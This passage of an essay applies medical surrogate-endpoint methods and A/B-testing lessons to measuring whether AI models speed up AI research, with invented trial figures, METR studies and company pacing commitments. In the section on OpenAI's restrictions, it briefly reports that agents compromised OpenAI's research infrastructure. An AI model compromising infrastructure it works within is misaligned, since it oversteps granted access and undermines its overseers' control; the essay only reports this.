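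*R*²(individual) = cov(*e*, *u*)² / [var(*e*) × var(*u*)].

In the second stage, each trial becomes a single point, and the analyst regresses the effects on progress on the effects on code:

βᵢ = *a* + *b*αᵢ + *r*ᵢ, with *R*²(trial) = cov(α, β)² / [var(α) × var(β)].

A trial-level *R*² of 1 would mean that a model's effect on code exactly determines its effect on progress. Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid if both values are sufficiently close to 1. In practice, they also require predictions precise enough to separate worthwhile effects from trivial ones. Neither the effect on code nor the effect on progress has to be statistically significant, which removes one of the obstacles in Prentice's criteria.

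They tried the method on four trials with 1,194 patients who had advanced ovarian cancer. The indicator was the time until the cancer progressed, and the outcome was survival. Four points are too few for a regression, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit, which gave 50 units in all. The individual-level *R*² was 0.89 and the trial-level *R*² was 0.94. They also fitted the line to the two larger trials alone and used it to predict the gains in log survival in the two smaller ones. The predicted gains were 0.17 and 0.10, and the observed gains were 0.14 and 0.03, well within the margin of error.

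All four ovarian trials compared the same two drug combinations, so the 0.94 describes how steady the relation was from hospital to hospital and is only weak evidence about a third combination. A company that split one or two trials by department in the same way would have the same limitation if every department tested the same AI model. It would learn little about the next model, the one it is asking about.

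### Strong among teams, useless across models

The two *R*² values come from separate covariances, and the equations don't require one to be high when the other is. For example, talented teams might write more code and make more progress, so that the correlation between the two is 0.9 within every trial and the individual-level *R*² is 0.81. If four models raise code by 1, 1, 3 and 3 units and progress by 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6 units, the models that add three units of code raise progress by the same average amount as those that add one, 0.4 units, so the trial-level *R*² is zero.

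Something close to this happened in breast cancer. Drug treatment before surgery sometimes leaves no detectable tumor, which doctors call a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who had a complete response had relapses and other bad events at less than half the rate of the others. But the trial-level *R*² was only 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.25. How much a drug raised the rate of complete responses barely predicted how much it would delay relapse.

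*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives hidden differences between patients and direct effects of the drugs as possible reasons, but the reason it considers arguably the most important is that doctors see the indicator and react to it. They may give more aggressive treatment after surgery to patients whose tumors did not disappear, and if that treatment works, a drug with few complete responses can end up with the same survival as a drug with many. An AI company could spoil its own trials in the same way. If managers notice that teams without the new model are merging less code and lend them extra chips or good engineers, those teams will catch up in progress, and code will look like a worse indicator than it is. The company should therefore fix each team's resources before the trial starts.

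The same method can also support using an indicator. In eight trials with 21,480 patients who had early HER2-positive breast cancer, disease-free survival predicted overall survival well. The correlation was 0.90 among patients and the trial-level *R*² was 0.85, though the researchers left out one outlying trial. Disease-free survival also gave results much sooner, since it took about 6 years for a fifth of the patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

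### Ten invented trials

In this example, which uses invented figures, an AI company has run ten trials, each with a different model. For each trial, the table compares teams with the model to teams without it, giving one ratio for the amount of merged code and another for the pace of research as scored by a panel.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
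| Code | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Pace | 1.04 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.58 |

In natural logarithms, the best-fitting line is

log pace effect = −0.10 + 0.40 × log code effect.

The trial-level *R*² is 0.70. The residual spread is 0.10, so a trial typically lands about 10 percent above or below the line. Each doubling of the effect on code is associated with a research pace about 32 percent higher. The point estimate of the intercept implies that a model with no effect on code would slow research by about 10 percent, perhaps because people need time to learn a new tool, but the intercept's confidence interval includes zero.

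To predict the next model's effect, the company needs a prediction interval, which allows for the scatter of individual trials as well as uncertainty about the line. With ten trials its half-width is about

2.31 × 0.10 × √(1 + 1/10) = 0.242,

where 2.31 is the multiplier for 95 percent coverage with eight degrees of freedom. This leaves out leverage, a term that grows as the new model moves away from the average of the old ones. If the eleventh model doubles merged code, the line predicts a pace 1.19 times as fast, but the interval runs from 0.94 to 1.52. The company could not even be confident that the model helps.

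How much would code have to rise before it could be? Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed reporting exactly this number, because people find a trial-level *R*² hard to interpret. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the indicator that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. Here it is the point at which the lower end of the prediction interval reaches zero:

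−0.10 + 0.40*x* − 0.242 = 0, so *x* = 0.855.

Since *x* is a logarithm, that is a 2.4-fold rise in code.

A commitment that takes effect when the pace doubles needs a bar of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, instead of zero. The upper end of the interval reaches that bar at about 4 times as much code, and the lower end at about 13 times.

| Rise in code | Predicted pace | 95% prediction interval | What the company can conclude |
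|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4x | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 | Research has probably sped up |
| 4x | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.0 | Below this level, a doubling is unlikely |
| 7.3x | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.6 | A doubling is as likely as not |
| 13x | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.2 | Above this level, a doubling is likely |

If a team's code count rises between 4x and 13x, it is uncertain whether its research pace has doubled. The chance of a doubling is about 10 percent at 5x and 87 percent at 10x, if the line is right. The eightfold rise Anthropic reported for the second quarter would fall in the middle of this range. That comparison is only for scale, because Anthropic's figure compares a whole company with its own past, while these invented trials compare teams working side by side. Doubling a team's research pace would also usually increase the pace of AI progress by less than a factor of two.

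### Outside the range of the trials

None of the ten models raised code by more than 3.4 times, so both of the doubling thresholds lie outside the data. The full formula for the half-width includes the leverage that the calculation above left out:

2.31 × 0.10 × √(1 + 1/10 + (*x* − 0.69)²/1.18).

Here 0.69 is the average log effect on code in the ten trials, and 1.18 is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The 2.4x threshold barely changes because it is within the range of the trials. The level below which a doubling is unlikely drops slightly, from 4x to 3.7x. But the level above which a doubling is likely rises from 13x to about 40x, because a small error in the slope causes a large error in predictions that far from the data.

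Running more trials of ordinary models would fix this slowly. One more trial of a model that raised code tenfold would bring the upper level back down to about 17x, if it fell on the same line with the same residual spread. Such a trial would also test whether the line stays straight. It might not, because code and other research work may be complements, in which case a line fitted between 1.2x and 3.4x would overstate the effect of a 13x increase.

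The relation between an indicator and the outcome can also change while the indicator stays within its old range. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten trials with 1,744 patients gave a trial-level *R*² of 0.98 between progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and overall survival. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found 0.46. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* links the drop to newer treatments available after the cancer progressed, which changed how long patients lived afterward. Results from trials of coding agents could likewise stop applying once models also choose which experiments to run.

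Buyse and colleagues describe predicting a new treatment's effect from a line fitted to earlier trials as a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology. For AI, the leap would rest on knowing what the new model does differently.

### What ten trials can establish

An *R*² of 0.70 sounds respectable, but with ten trials it is very imprecise. The usual way to get an interval is to convert the correlation *R*, here 0.84, to a scale on which its errors are nearly normal:

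*z* = ½ log[(1 + *R*)/(1 − *R*)], with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3).

For *n* = 10 this gives *z* = 1.21 ± 0.74. Converting back gives *R* between 0.44 and 0.96, and *R*² between roughly 0.2 and 0.9, so the indicator could be anywhere from nearly worthless to excellent.

Gillhaus, Goertz and colleagues point out in *Surrogatvalidierung durch Korrelation und Surrogate Threshold Effect* that, for a given observed correlation, the width of this interval depends only on the number of trials. Adding patients does not narrow it, and neither would adding teams. Larger trials measure each effect more precisely, which can raise the observed correlation if noise has been lowering it, but they can't replace more trials.

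Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of medical treatments, has put numbers on how good a surrogate must be. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) recommends different conclusions depending on where the 95 percent confidence interval for *R* lies:

| Interval for the trial-level correlation | Verdict | What an effect on the surrogate can show |
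|---|---|---|
| Entirely at or above 0.85 | Valid | An effect on the outcome |
| Entirely at or below 0.7 | Not valid | Nothing about the outcome |
| Anything else | Unclear | An effect on the outcome, but only if the surrogate threshold effect is clearly exceeded |

These verdicts apply when the validation study is highly reliable, and IQWiG draws weaker conclusions when it is not. IQWiG also acknowledges that no threshold for validity is generally accepted. Its cut-offs are arbitrary, but a company cannot adjust them afterward.

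The invented company's interval, 0.44 to 0.96, puts code in the "unclear" row. To reach the top row with ten trials, code would need an observed correlation of at least 0.96. With an observed correlation of 0.90, it would need about 86 trials.

The company would therefore have to use the threshold effect, which IQWiG also applies strictly: the whole confidence interval for the new treatment's effect on the surrogate has to be above the threshold. Say the eleventh model triples the amount of code, with a 95 percent interval from 2.2 to 4.1. Part of that interval is below the threshold of 2.4, so the company has no proof that the model speeds up research. IQWiG then looks at the narrower 80 percent interval, from about 2.45 to 3.7. That interval is entirely above the threshold, so the result would count as an "indication," one grade below proof.

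Few surrogates could meet these standards with the number of trials usually available. In simulations by Gillhaus and colleagues, a surrogate with a true correlation of 0.9 had less than a 6 percent chance of passing the correlation test with five trials. An 80 percent chance required a true correlation of 0.95 and at least 25 trials. The threshold effect is somewhat easier to use. *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (Buch and Schönstein, 2025) found that it had more power than the correlation test in every scenario simulated. But with five trials of 1,000 patients each and drugs that cut the rates of both progression and death by 30 percent, it produced proof only about 40 to 60 percent of the time, depending on how the interval was calculated.

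Both groups work for drug companies or their contractors, which would benefit from looser rules. Both suggest comparing the threshold with the best estimate of the effect on the surrogate or outcome instead of the lower end of an interval. But a handful of trials is too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and anyone can check the arithmetic behind the correlation test, which neither favors drug companies nor works against them.

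### Cancer's record

Oncologists have tested more surrogates by this method than anyone else, so their results are the best available guide to how often a plausible indicator passes. In 2015 Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed studies of surrogates for overall survival. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) reports that the review found 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival. The trial-level correlation was low (0.7 or less) for 34 of them, medium for 16, and high (at least 0.85) for 15. The review graded each pairing on the best estimate of its correlation. Fewer would have counted as high under IQWiG's rule, which uses the confidence interval.

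The evidence behind those grades was also incomplete. Only 5 of the 36 validation studies included a search for every relevant trial, published or unpublished. Those searches found 684 trials with relevant data, but the data were available for only 352. If companies are more willing to publish trials in which the surrogate and survival agree, including the missing trials would lower the correlations. AI companies publish even less about their internal trials, and they could produce the same bias by releasing only the trials that make their indicator look good.

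Regulators have often acted on surrogates without such evidence. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* examined 55 cancer drug approvals that the US Food and Drug Administration based on surrogates. The most robust kind of validation study had been done for 19 of them, and the correlation between surrogate and survival was low in 12 cases, medium in 4 and high in 3. Kemp and Prasad describe 36 earlier approvals, from 2004 to 2008. After a median of 4.4 years, 5 of the drugs had been shown to lengthen life, 18 had failed to do so in later trials, and the effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown.

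A 2019 update in the *European Journal of Cancer*, quoted in Links Medicus' *Association Between Surrogate End-points and Overall Survival in Oncology* (2019), again found low or modest correlations for most surrogates. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* looked at 18 appraisals of cancer treatments by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates but gave a measure of association with the final outcome for only six.

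*Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* reports that with chemotherapy and targeted drugs, a treatment's effect on tumor shrinkage often predicts its effect on cancer progression quite well, but both effects are usually only weakly or moderately associated with its effect on survival. An indicator can thus predict the next step in a chain well but the last step poorly. Even if a company showed that merged code predicts finished research tasks very well, it would still have to test whether merged code predicts AI progress.

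How well an indicator performs also depends on how it is defined. After radiotherapy for prostate cancer, doctors watch for a rise in a blood marker that suggests the cancer has returned. *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy* tested two versions of this surrogate against overall survival. The trial-level *R*² was 0.56 when the surrogate was the time until either recurrence or death, but only 0.16 when it was the time until recurrence alone. Much of the difference presumably arose because the first version counted deaths that also counted toward overall survival. An AI company's indicator would have a similarly inflated *R*² if it included some of the benchmarks that the company also used to measure progress.

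The cancer surrogates had advantages that AI indicators lack. Researchers had thought them promising enough to study and could test them against death, which is easy to measure. An untested AI indicator should therefore start with odds no better than 15 in 65.

### Short-term metrics in A/B tests

Online companies face a version of this problem closer to AI research, because they run the experiments themselves and constantly change their products. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of a feature and compares them with the rest. It usually wants to know whether people will still be using the service in six months, but most tests last only a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities have learned about estimating long-term effects from short tests.

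The surrogate index, developed by the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, combines several short-term metrics into one forecast of a long-term outcome. A company first uses records of past users to estimate the long-term outcome for each combination of metrics, such as clicks, comments and return visits in the first week. It then calculates this forecast for everyone in an experiment that tests a new feature. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average forecast for users with the feature and for users without it. An AI company could similarly use records of past research teams to forecast a year's progress from code, experiments and finished tasks in the first month.

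The forecast is reliable only under three strong assumptions. No unmeasured factor can affect both the short-term metrics and the outcome, the feature must affect the outcome only through those metrics, and the relation between metrics and outcome among past users must hold in the new experiment. Many of the specialists doubted that their own platforms met these conditions. Unmeasured free time, for example, increases a person's use of a service both this week and six months from now. In a 21-month experiment with advertising on Pandora, a music service, several methods based on observational data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

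The specialists therefore preferred to learn the relation from past experiments where they could, essentially the method of Buyse and colleagues. Researchers in the two fields know each other's work. For example, *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), a paper on A/B testing, cites both Buyse and colleagues and Prentice.

### Netflix's test of the surrogate index

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked a simple index against 1,098 test arms at Netflix. The index used the first 14 days of a metric to forecast the same metric on day 63. Statistical conclusions based on the forecasts agreed with those based on the actual day-63 results about 95 percent of the time.

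That figure is less impressive for an alarm than for a product team. The index achieved recall of 79 and 65 percent among tests that deserved a launch, meaning those with a positive and significant day-63 effect, so it missed 21 and 35 percent of the real improvements. Overall agreement can still be high because most tests find no clear effect, and the index can easily agree on those. If one test in ten deserved a launch and the index missed 35 percent of them, the misses would be only 3.5 percent of all tests. Netflix loses little when it overlooks an improvement to its recommendations, but a safety commitment would be a poor one if its indicator missed a third of real accelerations. Anyone validating an AI indicator should therefore report how many accelerations it catches as well as how often it agrees.

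Netflix later used its archive to choose a better metric. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) estimated the total gain Netflix would have made under each of several launch rules, using 123 past tests similar to those it expected to run. A new combination of metrics outperformed the old one, and Netflix has since calculated it for 257 tests. This method evaluates a rule by the decisions it would have led to, so nobody has to establish what causes what. An AI company could replay its own trials this way to see which trigger would have fired for the right models.

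### When noise looks like a relation

A/B testers have also run into a statistical problem that the ten-trial example ignored. A trial measures its effects on code and on progress with the same teams, so chance differences between the groups affect both estimates. If the stronger model happens to go to more talented teams, the trial will overestimate both effects. When the true effects are small, the resulting correlation between the estimates across trials can be mostly due to chance.

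In the single-trial example, the company had 180 teams, and among those with the same model, each additional unit of code went with 0.30 units of progress. Suppose it ran a hundred trials in which the "new" model was secretly the old one, so that all the true effects were zero. Regressing the estimated effects on progress against the estimated effects on code would still give a slope of about 0.30, because chance would put more of the talented teams in one group or the other. The individual-level association would then appear at the trial level, which the two-stage method is supposed to prevent. Sigerson and colleagues suggest checking for this by reshuffling the treatment labels in real experiments. This creates placebo trials with no true effects, so any relation left in them is noise.

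Several corrections are available. Larger experiments shrink the errors. A company can also estimate how the errors are correlated and subtract their contribution, or rely on the experiments with the strongest effects, though it would then be drawing its line through outliers. Another remedy is to split each trial at random into two halves that both contain treated and untreated teams. The luck in one half is unrelated to the luck in the other, so the company can take the effect on progress from half 1 and the effect on code from half 2. Noise in the code effects would still flatten the slope, but their agreement between the halves reveals how noisy they are. The corrected slope is

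*b* = cov(β from half 1, α from half 2) / cov(α from half 1, α from half 2).

In the placebo trials, both covariances would be close to zero, so the company would see that it had nothing to estimate. In the ten invented trials, the effects on code are probably large enough that the correction would be small, but the company would have to check.

### What AI companies can borrow

The biggest difference is the number of experiments. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 a year, yet even they often have too few long ones to learn a surrogate index from experiments alone. To estimate each metric's weight, a company needs at least as many long experiments as it has metrics, and in practice many more. Ten trials might support one indicator but could not support an index that combined code, running time, finished tasks and survey answers, so the company should choose its indicator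 before it looks at the results.

Long-running experiments are also an unrepresentative sample. Teams tend to stop a test early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad, so the archive contains few big effects. The invented company had the same gap above 3.4x, and real AI companies probably would too, since they wouldn't want to keep half their staff on an old model once the new one was clearly far better. Like Prentice, the specialists generally thought that a surrogate works only for treatments of the same kind. A surrogate learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking.

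The specialists found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself. For an AI company, that would mean asking the panel to score research progress after one month instead of six. Unless code predicted the six-month result better than those early scores, the only reasons to use it would be speed and cost.

Early measurements can also mislead, particularly when a change affects quality. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Similarly, poorly reviewed code could speed up a research team at first and slow it down later.

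## Finding experiments inside AI companies

Cancer researchers could test their surrogates because they had hundreds of trials to pool. AI has a handful of frontier developers, one history of progress to study, and no published experiments in which a company gave some research teams a stronger model and withheld it from others. This lack of trials is a serious objection to borrowing medicine's method of validating surrogates by regression across trials.

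But the regression's sample size depends on the number of treatments, not companies, and every new model is a treatment. Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Opus 5 between February and July 2026. If three companies each ran trials of four models a year, they would produce 12 trials annually. These would be less informative than trials of 12 unrelated drugs, because successive models resemble each other and the same people would be testing them. Still, the shortage exists largely because companies tend to give a new model to everyone at once, a practice they could change.

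Some comparisons also arise without a planned trial. OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra in the summer of 2026, and in November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The grades below are judgments of how well each comparison could isolate a model's effect on research progress.

| Comparison | What it could show | Main weakness | Grade |
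|---|---|---|---|
| Teams get a new model in random order | The model's effect on code and progress in real work | Teams share code and chips | Strong |
| Teams swap models halfway (crossover) | The same, with fewer teams | The first model's effects linger | Strong for short tasks, fair for long projects |
| Everyone does one fixed task with a randomly chosen model | Researcher uplift on that task | One task is a small part of research | Fair |
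| A coin flip allows or forbids AI on each task | The effect of AI compared with none | People refuse to work without AI | Strong in early 2025, weak now |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | What capabilities teams gain when they get the model | They all get it on the same day | Weak, but easy to improve |
| OpenAI's summer restrictions | Where computing power goes when a company restricts a model | Several things changed at once | Weak |

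### METR's trial of open-source developers

The best-known experiment on AI and programming speed is already out of date because it tested models from early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large public projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for a mean of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

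The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and usually recorded their screens. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

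The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they could not appear faster by splitting the work into smaller pieces. Each developer also worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between people mattered much less and a trial of 16 people could produce a usable estimate.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with economists predicting a 39 percent reduction and machine-learning researchers 38 percent. Before adjustment, tasks with AI took 34 percent longer, but by chance those tasks were slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take.

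Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. For example, the developers knew their projects very well and accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. The result is therefore weak evidence about new projects or unfamiliar code, and the researchers warned that later models might speed up the same developers.

The trial also incidentally tested an indicator, lines of code written. Developers wrote 47 percent more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. Because they also took longer, this is roughly 24 percent more per hour actually worked (1.47/1.19). Anyone tracking code output would have concluded that AI was speeding these developers up when it was actually slowing them down. Developers sometimes expanded a task when they had AI, so some of the extra code may have been useful, but it did not help them finish sooner.

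### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and abandoned its original design six months later. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people too.

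The trial was much larger than the first, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR (2026) considers these figures a probable lower bound on the time saved and only very weak evidence about how much had changed since early 2025.

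The developers who stayed in the trial caused a subtler problem. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 40 percent of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20 percent. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a quarter of the remaining tasks benefit from AI, and the trial will show a saving of 12.5 percent. As AI improves, people withhold more tasks, so a trial designed this way can miss the acceleration it is meant to detect.

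Developers also dropped tasks after the coin flip, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they could not say how long either had taken.

METR listed several alternatives. Shorter, more intense experiments with higher pay might keep people participating. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but more people would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. METR could also give everyone the same task, as it did in its November pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6.

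That pilot suggests that the most practical solution is to compare a new model with the previous one. Nobody has to work without AI, and if a company gives both models code names, people may not be sure which one they have. Recruitment is also easier for an employer than it was for METR, since an employer decides which tools its staff can use.

However, such a comparison leaves out the baseline without AI that Anthropic's threshold requires. A company could multiply the results of successive trials to estimate the total speedup. If each of three new models makes teams 1.3 times as fast as the one before, the three together make them 2.2 times as fast. But the errors also accumulate. If each trial has a standard error of 0.09 on the log scale, the interval around 2.2 runs from 1.6 to 3.0. The first trial would also need a baseline, and hardly anyone at these companies still works as they did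 in 2023.

### How many teams a trial needs

The simplest trial gives a new model to a random half of the teams. The number of teams it needs in each half is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln *k*)².

Here *k* is the effect the company wants to be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of research pace across teams. The two numbers in brackets give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Suppose σ is 0.5, so that about one team in six works more than 1.65 times as fast as a typical team. To detect a 1.3-fold effect, the company then needs 57 teams in each half, or 114 in total.

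In a crossover trial, every team works with both models, half of them starting with the new one and half with the old one. Each team is compared with itself, so lasting differences between teams cancel out. If a team's results in the two periods have a correlation of ρ, the total number of teams is

*n* = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln *k*)².

With a correlation of 0.8, that comes to about 12 teams, or 14 with a correction for such a small sample.

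A crossover in AI research would make half of the teams give up the new, better model midway, and METR's experience suggests they wouldn't want to. Those teams would also keep whatever they had built with it, which would make the old model look better than it is. For example, a team that used the new model to write better tools in March would still have those tools after switching to the old model in April.

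In a staggered release, teams switch from the old model to the new one in a random order and don't switch back. With three groups of teams, nobody has the new model in the first month, one group has it in the second, two in the third and all three in the fourth. In the second and third months, the company can compare teams that have the model with teams that are still waiting. It can also compare each team's results with its own earlier ones.

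| Design | Teams needed if ρ = 0.8 | Teams needed if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves, measured once | 114 | 114 |
| Two halves, also measured before the trial | 42 | 86 |
| Staggered release to three groups over four periods | 21 | 48 |
| Crossover | 12 | 29 |

The figures for the staggered release assume that the model's effect appears immediately and then stays constant. If teams take weeks to learn how to use it, the company needs longer periods. The design in the second row is a useful fallback, because measuring every team once before the trial takes little effort and cuts the number of teams needed by almost two thirds when results are stable.

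Most companies have too few teams to detect small effects. Detecting a 1.1-fold effect would take more than 430 teams in each half of a simple trial, or 87 in a crossover even with a correlation of 0.8. Successive models may often differ by about that much.

A company can use a staggered release to test its indicators with little loss of research output. This may matter to companies that are reluctant to keep a better model from their own researchers. For example, a company with 180 teams could release the model to 21 of them in three groups at monthly intervals, and to everyone else immediately. The month before release serves as the first period, so the three groups wait zero, one and two months. If the model makes teams 1.3 times as fast, the company loses about 1 percent of its research output over those three months.

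### What to measure in a few weeks

A trial that lasts a few months needs an outcome that can change within that time. Anthropic gave 400 social scientists two months of access to its coding agent, Claude Code, and compared them with a control group after six months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that those given access had started 14 percent more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers.

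Coding agents may make it easier to start research than to finish it, in which case a count of new projects would be a poor indicator of results. But six months is a short time to write a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to some. The two groups also differed less in their use of AI than the design suggests. Of the researchers with free access, 42 percent used AI for data analysis, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering free access, which changed most people's habits very little.

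Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. They produced more research than those who had not, but this may be because productive people adopt new tools sooner. A company that compared its heavy and light AI users would have the same problem, so it needs to assign access at random.

AI research produces measurable outcomes sooner than journal articles do. OpenAI describes much of the work as aiming to integrate improvements into a core model. A company could count each team's improvements that pass an independent check and weight each one by the computing power it saves in a small training run, which can take hours or days. This is a much more direct measure of progress than merged code, but some savings disappear at full scale, so the company should later check which ones remain. The measure would also undervalue teams working on ideas that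 take a year to produce results.

Short trials have the advantage that less else changes while they run. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year, and that this alone increases the effective input to AI research about 1.6-fold a year. Over six months, the increase would be about 1.28-fold. A company that compared its teams before and after a release could therefore see nearly the 1.3-fold effect it was looking for even if the new model made no difference. Over two weeks, the growth in computing power would add only about 2 percent. Comparing teams with and without the model in the same month removes the problem, as long as both groups get the same share of the new chips.

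### When teams affect one another

If a team with the new model fixes a slow data pipeline, teams in the same company without the model benefit too, and the trial underestimates the model's effect. If the model makes teams 1.3 times as fast and a third of that gain (on a log scale) spreads to the teams without it, the measured speedup falls to 1.19 times, and a simple trial needs 128 teams in each half instead of 57.

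Shared chips distort the result in the opposite direction. If teams with the new model use more of them, the other teams slow down, and the model looks better than it is. Both distortions can occur in the same trial, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

Fixing each team's computing power before the trial prevents most of the second distortion. To handle shared code, the company could assign the model to whole departments, so teams that use each other's work are in the same group. But a company with 180 teams may have only 15 departments, far too few for a simple trial that splits them in half.

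The company could instead measure the spillover by giving the model to a quarter of the teams in some randomly chosen departments and to three quarters of the teams in the others. Comparing the teams without the model across the two kinds of department would show how much they gain or lose from their neighbors' use of it. This takes more teams, but it would also give the company some idea of what to expect when everyone has the model.

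### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August

OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training on July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with heavy restrictions, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. On August 7, OpenAI required Astra to run only in research environments with higher security.

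In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had received about a quarter of the total beforehand, and that the total fell by about 2 percent.

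Teams working on other models are not a valid control group for teams that depended on Astra, because they gained computing power when the restrictions began. By Greenblatt's rough formula, 17.2 percent more computing power would speed up their algorithmic research by about 7 percent. The comparison might otherwise have served as a trial, since the restrictions came suddenly and their timing had nothing to do with how well any team was doing.

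The July figures are even harder to use. They cover OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and most of the computing power for Astra-class experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements. Researchers were also rebuilding their tools. Any of these changes could have caused a fall in research output in those weeks.

A more basic mismatch is that the published figures cover experiments *on* Astra, whereas the treatment of interest is the help researchers get *from* a model. OpenAI could learn something about that help if it kept records of which teams had been using Astra as an assistant and lost it. The episode does clearly show how quickly computing power moves. An observer who watched only Astra would have seen activity fall by more than half in a week when the total hardly changed.

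### Anthropic's 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes limits on how quickly companies use new models to build the next ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

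Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, but its purpose is safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Although the company has not presented it as a way to measure anything, it could be used to measure whether a better model speeds up research. Capabilities researchers switch to the better model on day 15, a date the company fixed in advance. Safety researchers can presumably use it from the first day, since the commitment does not cover their work, so they provide a comparison group. If capabilities teams speed up after day 15 relative to safety teams, the new model is a likely reason.

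The effect may be hard to see. During the wait, people carry on with the best model already in use, which *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes as only slightly behind. Even if the new model made researchers 1.3 times as fast, each would lose only three days' work at the old pace by going ten working days without it.

Researchers who know a better model is coming may also save up the tasks that suit it. Their output would then dip before day 15 and jump afterward, which would exaggerate the model's effect. Safety research is a different kind of work, so the same model may help it to a different degree.

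The first few weeks will be especially hard to interpret because Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a pretraining run at the same time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects this delay to matter less for dangerous capabilities than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept it up for years. But postponing the run could free up chips for experiments while researchers wait for a new model.

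Anthropic could fix most of these problems by ending the wait at different times for different teams. A random third of the participating teams could get the model on day 15, another third on day 29 and the rest on day 43. The original wait would then serve as the first period of a staggered release. Because two weeks of results are noisy, the company should make the safer assumption of the lower correlation in the table above and plan for about 48 teams. Those teams would wait an extra 14 days on average, no longer than the delay Anthropic has already accepted for all of its capabilities research.

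### Pooling results through an auditor

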